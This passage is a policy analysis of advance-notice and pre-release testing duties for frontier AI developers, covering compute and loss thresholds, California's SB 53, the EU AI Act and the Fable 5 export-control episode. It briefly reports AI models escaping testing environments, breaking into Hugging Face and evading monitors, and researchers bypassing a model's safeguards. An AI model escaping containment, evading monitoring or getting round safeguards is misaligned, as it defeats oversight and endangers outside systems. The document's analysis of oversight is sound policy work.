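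The number of notices also matters to the authority. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (April 2025) forecast how many released models would exceed each threshold. They expected the world's total AI compute to grow about fourfold a year and estimated the share that would go into training models for release. They then divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

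| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Forecast total by the end of 2028 (median) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

These are running totals of models worldwide. Some will never enter Europe or the United States, but the data also leave out many less prominent models. Kaplan's disclosure is another reason for caution, because the forecast relies on outside estimates of compute and assumes that older patterns of spending will hold. Still, officials could manage short notices for even 306 models over several years, though evaluating each model in depth would be much more work.

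A relative threshold would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning consider a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, with little growth, so an office could plan its staffing around that number.

But a developer cannot know whether its run is within a factor of ten of the largest if its rivals keep their compute secret, as the leading companies generally do. The authority would have to collect the figures in confidence and announce a new threshold from time to time. A relative rule would also make the problem of efficient models worse. If the largest run took 10^27 FLOP, the figure that Sacks associated with leading models, the threshold would be 10^26, and most of the year's Claude models would again fall below it. Although a relative threshold is a good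 way to ration the authority's attention, it is a poor way to decide which models the authority should know about, because a model that can design pathogens is no safer when another company has trained a larger one.

### Capability tests

Capability tests would catch a model trained with little compute as readily as one trained with a lot. A law could require notice when a model beats the best publicly available model on a set of tests, or when it can perform a particular dangerous task. The European rules already use capability this way when the Commission designates a model below the compute threshold. But the Commission designates a model only after discovering it, so designation does not provide advance notice.

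The main drawback of capability tests is that their results come late. In the worked example, useful results would arrive around the end of pretraining on day 69 at the earliest, whereas the plan existed on day −60. If the company tested promptly, it could still give notice before internal deployment on day 90. If it were free to choose when to test, the notice would come much later.

The law would therefore need a testing schedule, since post-training produces a series of slightly different versions and none is obviously the one to test. The schedule could require a developer to test at the end of pretraining and again after each additional 10^25 FLOP, which in the example would mean roughly every two weeks during reinforcement learning. Whether the developer had to send the authority another notice would depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler likewise suggest combining compute with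 capability evaluations as compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

### Pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a measure, which developers can obtain during pretraining. It scores how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, and the overall loss is the average across the text. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A loss of 0.7 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, meaning the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

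Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, which is that developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not claim to know which ones.

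The proposal concerns limits on development, but the same numbers could trigger a notice. Loss has an important advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a better algorithm, as well as when the developer buys more chips. Developers can also predict loss from small trial runs, so they could give notice before training if they expect a model to pass a certain level.

The notice would need to come early. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the data that OpenAI published with the proposal, which cover 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, OpenAI would take 11 months to reduce loss from 0.70 to 0.68. At the later rate, it would take about seven weeks, which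 is shorter than the pretraining period in the worked example. OpenAI has acknowledged that its sample is small, so the exact rates are less certain than the direction of the change.

Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks to basing a limit on it, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary. Loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift it by changing how they train or how they format the test. A cap on loss would also push them towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

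The first drawback is hard to dismiss given the figures that accompany the reply, which compare loss with Anthropic's index of overall capability, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but very different capabilities. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but it scores well below o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds the same pattern over a longer period, with little change in loss in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Under a notice duty based on loss alone, an authority would have learned almost nothing while OpenAI developed the reasoning models that changed the field.

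Loss per token is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token without making its models better. An authority could correct for this by measuring loss per character on a secret text that it supplied to every developer, but this measure would still leave out reinforcement learning.

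Kaplan's worry about pushing developers towards reinforcement learning applies more to a cap than to a notice. A company might redesign its training to avoid having to stop, but it would be very unlikely to do so to avoid filing a form. Loss could therefore be useful in a notice even if it makes a bad limit, as long as the notice also covers what happens after pretraining.

Kaplan would instead track several measures together, including overall capability, a model's ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. A developer can forecast this speedup but can measure it directly only after its own researchers start using the model.

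## Notice before a model is used inside the company

A developer's own staff are usually the first to use a new model for real work, and some of that work is more sensitive than anything customers would use it for. Charnock and colleagues call this sensitive work "privileged tasks", which include AI research, machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and maintaining the systems the company uses to build its models. A model doing these tasks may have access to weights and training pipelines that outside users never get. If it pursues goals its developers did not intend, or if someone has tampered with it, it could skew safety research, put exploitable flaws into the company's code or poison the training data for its successor.

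None of this depends on a model's release. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice brief, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address risky non-public uses as well as public releases. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a research model available only inside OpenAI had the broadest confirmed role, according to the OpenAI technical report that Andrš (2026) quotes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*.

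Some risks arise only after release. Someone outside the company cannot get help with a pathogen from a model that only employees can use. Notice before internal deployment therefore mainly addresses theft, misuse by insiders, models that act against their developer's wishes, and research that speeds up faster than anyone outside realises.

### How long companies use models before release

In the best-known case, GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, according to the model's system card (the safety document published with it), which Pistillo (2025) cites in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so the model was available internally from about September 2022. OpenAI spent part of that period on safety testing, so it may have started using the model for real internal work later.

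The statement that Anthropic's staff used Mythos widely in the later stages of its development includes no date. Anthropic did report a fourfold average increase in staff productivity from Mythos Preview, a figure Charnock and colleagues cite. They also quote OpenAI's disclosure that its researchers used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. Both companies were already using models to build models, and outsiders know this because the companies chose to disclose it.

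Some models are never released. In the report it published after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI still described the research model involved as internal-only. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far stronger than anything they sold, and that staff were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies do hold back their strongest models, a duty that attaches at release will not cover them.

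### What California learns under SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the main American law that expressly covers internal use. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that pass the 10^26 threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework that addresses catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, and explain how the company reviews its safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively internally".

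The company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses and communicates to the office. Charnock and colleagues point out that the law does not specify what a developer should disclose about internal deployments.

These summaries are regular reports, not advance notice. Suppose a company sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter, and on 5 April it starts using a new model to rewrite its training code. The state will first read about the risks of that use on 30 June, 86 days later. If the company has not finished its assessment by then, it may have nothing to summarise until the end of September. If it releases the model on 20 June, the public will know about it before the state gets the summary. If the company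 had to give seven days' notice before internal deployment, the state would hear about the use by 29 March.

However, the summary can describe what happened once people started using the model, while a notice on 29 March could contain only test results and plans. An authority needs the reports to learn about risk over time, and it needs the notice to have a chance to ask questions before the model gets into the training code.

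The law's first year has produced little public evidence about the summaries, which SB 53 exempts from public-records requests. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, says the law is meant to generate evidence for later policy. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies are supposed to verify what the companies claim. The study finds that verification is unfinished and that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. It leaves open basic questions, including how detailed the companies' frameworks should be and how officials should sort the incident information they receive.

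This matters for any notice duty that California might add, because a summary can wait until someone has time to read it, but a notice that arrives a week before a model gets access to the training pipeline is useless unless someone qualified reads it that week. One of the study's authors has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which gives the office some of the expertise it would need.

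SB 53's incident reporting did not make up for the lack of advance notice. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the law did not cover the OpenAI break-in and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, called this a mistake. The law defines reportable incidents narrowly. For example, a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury.

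California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cites efforts by AI agents to defeat companies' security protocols, and notes a new law that sets up a system for certifying independent organisations to review models. A state report went further in November, according to the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report recommends independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, openness about automated AI research, and power to order an emergency shutdown. The announcement does not mention notice before internal use, but the testing would probably require it, because a verifier must know when a company plans to start relying on a model to examine it beforehand.

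### Whether the EU AI Act covers internal use

The AI Act does not specify whether it covers models that a company uses only in-house. Pistillo, who works at the safety organisation Apollo Research, calls this an open question and argues that the Act should cover such models in most cases.

He begins with the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, the larger piece of software through which people use the model. The Act applies to a company that puts a system "into service", which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". The natural reading is that a developer puts a system into service when it gives its own staff in Europe a new coding agent. The Act also applies to organisations located in the Union that use AI systems, and to foreign companies when the output of their systems is used there. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and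 Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of the memorandum, adds a fourth ground, that a developer places a system on the market by using it within its own business. This reading is the furthest from the ordinary meaning of the words, and he can make his argument without it.

The strongest textual objection is that the Act refers only to "placing on the market" for general-purpose models, not to putting them into service, so a company could argue that no duty arises until it offers the model to someone else. Pistillo answers that staff rarely use a bare model. The developer builds it into a system with tools and permissions, and Recital 97 of the Act treats a model as placed on the market once its developer has integrated it into a system and put that system into service.

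Recital 97 also supports the opposing argument. It says the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for third parties and do not affect people's rights. A model that sorts the company's invoices probably qualifies for the exception. A model that writes the training code for the company's next commercial release seems essential to a product, but the company could dispute that and claim the exception.

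Another objection relies on the Act's exemption for systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Apollo Research reads this exemption narrowly because the Act distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products, and European chemicals law, which draws a similar line, associates scientific research with controlled conditions and laboratory scale. Under this reading, a model built to study how neural networks work could qualify, but a general model that also helps to develop commercial products could not. Apollo concedes that the Commission might take a broader view and include research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider, which would bring much frontier AI work closer to the exemption.

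Finally, the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market or a system is in service. A company might argue that everything it does with an unreleased model is development. Apollo replies that the exclusion covers only the time before any deployment, internal or external. This holds only if internal use counts as putting a system into service, so it adds little to the original argument. The dispute depends on whether "own use" means what it appears to mean, and whether that meaning also applies to models under Recital 97.

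Pistillo's reading seems better for models that do research on commercial successors. Andrš, writing in Lawfare in September 2026, likewise warns companies not to assume that models they keep in-house are out of scope. No company can rely on either view until the Commission or a court settles the matter.

Even if Pistillo's position were fully accepted, European law would not require notice of internal deployment. Article 52 requires notice based on a model's training compute, with no further notice when staff begin to use the model. A company that plans a European release will send the Article 52 notice anyway, so the legal dispute matters most for models that companies never intend to release.

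Companies must give more detail if they sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary code through which they can show that they comply with the Act. A signatory's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. But the company prepares this report for placing the model on the market, and by then it may have been using the model for months.

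Several of Pistillo's routes also have a geographic weakness, because they depend on use, staff or output in the Union. An American developer could restrict an internal model to its offices in San Francisco and argue that nobody had used the model or its output in Europe. It would only have to switch off access for some of its employees. A notice duty in the place where the developer does most of its research would be much harder to escape.

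### What the notice could contain

Charnock and colleagues sort what developers should disclose about internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They intend these disclosures for public documents and periodic reports, and some of the information cannot exist before internal use starts.

| Category | Examples | What the developer would know before first use |
|---|---|---|
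| Capabilities | Scores on tests related to automating AI research; relation to the company's public models; share of internal computing that goes to internal models | Early test scores and the model's relation to others, but no usage figures |
| Usage | Types of task; how long the model works without human steering; share of changes to training pipelines that an expert reviews | Only plans |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring; attempts by the company to defeat its own safeguards; tests of whether the model can evade monitors | Most of it, if the company has done the work |
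| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; planned responses to worrying behaviour | Nearly all of it |

A notice before first use should therefore focus on safeguards and permissions, which the company has to decide on beforehand anyway. Usage figures belong in a later report, where officials can compare them with the plans. For example, if a company said that an expert would review every change to its training pipeline, and the later report shows that experts reviewed 40 per cent of changes, the authority can ask about the difference.

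Outside reviewers can find problems in a company's internal safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein, of the evaluation group METR, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and discovered several new vulnerabilities. He needed access from Anthropic to do this, and a written notice would not have revealed flaws the company did not know about. But an authority could use notice to decide when to ask for such access, ideally before the company starts using the model.

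Leaks are a bigger worry here than at release. News that a company has moved much of its computing to internal research could push rivals to do the same, as Charnock and colleagues acknowledge, and details of monitoring could help a model evade it. They suggest reporting confidentially and normalising the computing figures to show a trend without revealing the totals. A notice is easier to keep secure because it can leave out most of these figures.

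### When internal use begins

A release has a public date, but internal use usually spreads from a few engineers to the whole company, so a legislature has to decide which point in that spread triggers the duty to give notice. In the earlier example, the company starts using the model internally on day 90 and releases it on day 200. Suppose that 20 engineers use it as a coding assistant from day 90, and a research team adopts it on day 97. The company then lets it change training code by itself on day 104 and opens it to more than 500 employees on day 125.

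| Starting point | Day | Days before release | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First staff use | 90 | 110 | Hard to separate from testing |
| First use in research | 97 | 103 | Nearly all work at an AI company can count as research |
| First agent with write access | 104 | 96 | The law must say write access to what |
| Use by more than 500 people | 125 | 75 | One person can run many agents |

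A duty triggered by first staff use would give the most warning, but it would often cover activity that nobody needs to know about. Trying a model on a real coding problem is a normal way to find out whether it works, so the duty would either produce notices about trivial experiments or encourage companies to call everything testing. Companies have tried similar evasions under merger law.

A notice duty that applies when a model is used for research targets the danger more closely. The privileged tasks that Charnock and colleagues list help define "research". But the list is broad, and even asking a model to summarise a paper counts as using it for research. The law would have to require notice before regular use in a privileged task and exempt occasional questions.

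Write access means permission to change files or settings, not just read them. This is the easiest starting point to verify because somebody has to grant the permission, the company's systems normally record it, and an inspector can look up the date. But almost every coding agent can write to something, if only to one engineer's copy of some code, so a workable rule would list the systems that matter, such as training code, model weights, safety monitors and the software that allocates computing power. It would still miss a model whose suggestions engineers copy into the training code without reading them.

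The number of users is the wrong measure of internal use for agents, although it is simple to count and SB 53's phrase about using a model "extensively internally" suggests it. An engineer who directs 1,000 agents overnight may be running a larger internal deployment than 500 colleagues with a chatbot. Pistillo describes a range from light help with office work to systems that might one day run large parts of a company autonomously. The number of users would fall as a company moved toward the autonomous end of that range.

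The best rule would probably require notice before a model is regularly used in a privileged task or first given write access to a listed system, whichever comes earlier. In the example, the earlier date is day 97. The first condition covers models that influence people through research, and the second gives inspectors a record to check when a company says its research use was only casual.

These starting points all leave out the testing itself, which can go wrong. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. A developer can't give notice of an escape it doesn't expect, but it can tell the authority beforehand that it plans to test a model on dangerous tasks with internet access. Because such a test is a separate event, it would need its own notice duty, along with prompt reports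 when a test goes wrong.

### A notice for every checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. Developers save many checkpoints and may give each new one to their staff, so a duty to give notice before internal use of any new model could produce a very large number of notices. If the company in the example gave its staff a new checkpoint every day from day 90 until reinforcement learning ended on day 156, it would send more than 60 notices about what most people would call a single model. If several companies did this, an office with a small staff would stop reading the notices.

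The objection succeeds only against a badly drafted duty. A law could require one notice when a model enters internal use and another only after a substantial change. For periodic reporting of test scores, Charnock and colleagues suggest a report at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. Notices could also be tied to compute. If a new one were due after each additional 10^25 FLOP of training, the company in the example would send one notice at the start and four more by day 156. A compute threshold would miss changes that use little compute but have a large effect, so new permissions on the listed systems should also require a notice, even if the model has not changed.

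*Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, recommends the more radical step of choosing developers for review instead of individual models, because current systems' abilities come from a combination of the model, computing power and scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). If that is right, a company can make its internal systems more capable without training anything, and a notice duty triggered by each new checkpoint would produce many notices without covering that improvement.

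The group has since applied this thinking to internal research by proposing a framework under which companies would tell the US government how they use AI to develop new models. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the proposal on 26 October. The proposal came while a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with developers.

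*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the blueprint Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August, defines "deployment" to include internal as well as external use. It proposes that covered developers report every quarter on the automation of their AI research, and report any material change in it within four business days of discovering the change. The proposal is modeled on American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly accounts and report certain important events within days.

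The filings would rest mainly on figures that an auditor can check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work and the share of the AI's output that a person examines. Developers' own estimates of how many researchers the AI is worth would only supplement these figures. The company would also have to say whether its staff can effectively supervise the work, for example whether they can still intervene before an output enters the research process, and whether the output arrives too fast for anyone to assess. These questions are better than questions about checkpoints because they apply to whatever version of the model is running that week and because the answers get worse as the danger grows.

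"Material change" is the weak part, because the developer decides whether a change is material and when the change was discovered. A company that doesn't look closely may never discover one. The blueprint reduces this problem by requiring records, allowing government examinations and penalizing knowingly false statements, while ensuring that no developer is penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. Rules could also define some changes as material in advance, perhaps including a drop in human review from 80 per cent of outputs to 50 per cent.

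Thresholds of that kind could also draw on a proposal in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The government would specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company exceeded one, incentives would steer its resources towards spreading existing AI more widely or making automated research safer. The proposal is meant to control the pace of development, which an authority can do only if it knows that a company is approaching a threshold. The same thresholds could determine when notice is due.

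The four-day filing comes after the change, so it isn't advance notice. A company can't give advance notice when a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at research. But many material changes are planned, such as letting agents merge code without human review. A law could require notice four business days before planned changes and keep the blueprint's deadline for unplanned ones.

Four days would give an authority enough time to ask questions, but it would need a further power to stop the change. In extreme cases, the blueprint would let senior federal officials order an immediate, temporary halt to internal deployment. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. Officials would have a much better chance of assembling that evidence within 72 hours if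 they had received details of the safeguards, permissions and test results a few days earlier.

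## Notice before a model is released

Shortly before a release, a developer can let officials run their own tests on almost exactly what customers will receive, including the safeguards against misuse. Before training, the developer can give them only a forecast, and before internal use, only early test results and a list of permissions.

A duty at this point also interferes least with research. Developers train and discard many experimental models, so a release duty applies only to the few they want outsiders to use. Officials can make good use of the time before release even if they have no power to stop it. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, banks and power companies can use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers can use it too.

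### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), follows this reasoning. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", which officials help to choose.

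The 30 days therefore end when partners get the model, which may be well before the public gets it. Suppose the company in the earlier example gives partners its model on day 180 and launches it publicly on day 200. Government access could begin on day 150, six days before reinforcement learning ends, so officials might start by testing a model that is still changing. The order also sets no minimum, so a single day of access would comply with its wording.

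Officials finished the detailed framework on time, at the start of August, but did not publish it. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment that logs who uses it, and employees have limited access. Axios does not specify whose employees, but if the limit applies to the developer's own staff, the framework also restricts internal deployment for up to a month.

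Fortune (2026) found that much of the industry does not know the thresholds or who the trusted partners are. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that a White House official told reporters the government need not "broadcast" a document just because it is unclassified. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the text. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including a seven-page framework dated 31 July. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list.

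Keeping the test questions secret is sensible, because developers could otherwise train their models to pass or fail them. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to defend, because a company outside the meetings cannot plan for a review whose terms it has never seen.

### The Secure AI Act

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to let the NSA's AI Security Center examine a frontier model at least 21 calendar days before the developer "introduces" it "into interstate or foreign commerce." The developer would have to supply the weights and the software needed to run them.

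The bill covers a model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health and safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would design the tests for this and revise them periodically. The bill has no compute threshold, so it could cover capable models that use less than 10^26 FLOP. Its definition also accounts for what someone could do with a model after removing its safeguards. This makes coverage harder to predict, because the developer must judge at least three weeks before launch what other people could turn its model into.

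The bill makes only access mandatory, although Sen. Warner's office (2026) describes it as establishing a mandatory testing environment. The NSA would send the developer guidance, which the developer could ignore. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that release would not depend on the NSA finishing its tests, and that the bill has no procedure for disputes about the results. In effect, the bill requires access and a 21-day waiting period, but not approval.

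A developer that failed to give access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. Over a year, that comes to $36.5 million, or about 7 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. This minimum would matter far less to the leading developers unless a court set a higher fine. Before enforcing the duty, the Attorney General would have to warn the developer and allow it seven days to withdraw the model and give the NSA access. A developer that did both would apparently pay nothing, even if the model had been on sale for months.

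This scheme works poorly for published weights. The developer cannot withdraw them, so it cannot use the seven days to comply. The fine applies while the developer controls the model, but the developer could argue that it lost control when strangers downloaded copies.

Giving a regulator sensitive reports creates an espionage risk, and the risk would be greater under this bill because the government would hold the model weights themselves. Testing on the developer's own servers would avoid the extra copy, but the developer might then see the classified tests. A legislature has to accept one of these risks or pay for a facility that both the government and the developer trust.

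Warner introduced the bill on 21 July. The American Institute of Physics lists no cosponsors for it in *Secure AI Development Act of 2026*, and King & Spalding thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

### Other proposals

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed mandatory testing before release. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) contrasts the two plans. OpenAI would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluate models without the power to block their release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Under Anthropic's plan, which resembles aircraft certification, the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing.

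| Design | What the developer provides | When | Power to stop release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary access | Up to 30 days before partners receive the model | None in the order |
| Secure AI Act | Compulsory access, including weights | At least 21 days before the model enters commerce | None |
| OpenAI's plan | Compulsory evaluation by CAISI | Before release, with a deadline for CAISI | None |
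| Anthropic's plan | Compulsory testing | Before deployment | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | A published report | By the day of deployment | None |

When a company's report is due on launch day, as it is under SB 53, the public learns what the company tested, but an authority has no time to act before release.

Other American drafts focus on the power to block models. In September, Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would let the government stop certain unsafe models, subject to challenge in federal court. Reuters' account of the terms, as relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), mentions no notice period, and the senators had published no text. But Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing, which would give officials some warning.

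Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let Commerce ask a federal court to block a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes no requirement for advance notice of release in this bill either. It does describe a requirement that independent evaluators report an imminent risk to Commerce within 72 hours of finding it, but they might not find it until after the launch. A power to block releases is of little use if officials learn of a release on the day it happens, so both drafts need a notice period.

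### Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Government testing before release is older than the 2026 order. The Congressional Research Service describes earlier agreements under which Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after their public release. The agreements did not make the results public or include every frontier developer.

Anthropic released two models on 9 June 2026, a week after the order. Fable 5 went to the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. In the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a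 "universal jailbreak", a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

On the afternoon of 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

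Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities. It then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the researchers' technique. By Anthropic's account, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

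OpenAI had meanwhile shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6, and officials asked it to release the model to a small group first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first such request to an American AI company before a launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Twelve days later, the administration agreed to a broad launch.

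Officials had ample notice of Fable 5, but they apparently learned of the bypass that alarmed them from Amazon, and only after the launch. If the bypass was serious, weeks of testing had missed it, and more notice might have helped. Anthropic maintains that it was minor. In that case, the problem was that officials had helped to test the model without settling how bad a flaw had to be to justify withdrawing it, and more notice would not have fixed that.

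### Did voluntary notice become licensing?

The Center for American Progress concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and bases its argument on the sequence of steps. Commerce forced Anthropic's models offline ten days after the order disclaimed licensing. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted a limited launch that its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called "bad news". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). A company that has watched this will probably treat the next request as mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval.

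The administration maintains that the framework is voluntary. Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a licensing regime, because it invokes no statute that would allow one. Fortune reported that the companies at the White House's August meeting agreed to the arrangement.

But Commerce restricted Fable 5 under export law, without needing the order. According to HSF Kramer, the department can send an "is informed" letter requiring a particular exporter to get a licence for a particular product. Commerce had never before used export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model, and the courts have not settled whether it may. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over its loss of access, while Anthropic chose to cooperate.

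Anthropic had given officials access to Fable 5 before the launch, and the Commerce Department restricted the model anyway. This complicates the claim that the government was punishing a company for refusing a voluntary request. A developer could reasonably conclude that giving notice had not protected Anthropic. Still, for several weeks two leading developers could not offer their best models widely until officials agreed, so for those models the process worked like approval.

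According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld records include 28 messages, dated 25 June to 17 September, that told AI companies which partners were cleared to use a covered model before release. The government says it took the names from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. So even a notice about who will receive a model early can contain commercial secrets.

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objects to making this kind of process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with clear technical standards. Such a statute should specify what finding justifies a delay and how long the delay can last. Otherwise, a developer required to give notice won't know what else officials will ask for.

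### Are 21 or 30 days enough?

Bargaining may explain the length of the review period better than any estimate of how long testing takes. The website Tech Jacks Solutions relays unconfirmed reports that an earlier draft of the order required a 90-day review, and that the leading companies pushed for 14 days.

The work done before recent launches gives a better idea of the time required. OpenAI spent "multiple weeks" attacking and strengthening GPT-5.6's safeguards. Its automated search for universal jailbreaks used more than 700,000 hours on chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. An authority that wanted to repeat the search in 21 days would need about 1,400 such chips running continuously.

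The authority would also need enough testers. Anthropic does not give an exact figure for the hours spent testing Fable 5's safeguards, but suppose it was 3,000. A period of 21 calendar days contains about 15 working days, or 120 hours for each tester, so the authority would need 25 qualified testers working full-time. With 30 days, it would need about 18. A government can afford that, but it could not recruit the team after the notice arrived. Khan similarly argues that OpenAI's plan would have force only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. An earlier notice, before training, would help the authority have its staff and tools ready.

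Repairs take additional time. Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, during which Anthropic investigated one bypass, trained a new classifier and had it tested. The two sides probably spent some of that time negotiating, though both had strong reasons to hurry. If officials found a similar flaw on day 10 of a 21-day notice period, an 18-day repair would end a week after the launch date, but it would just fit into a 30-day period. METR's reviewer spent three weeks, the full length of the shorter period, attacking only some of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

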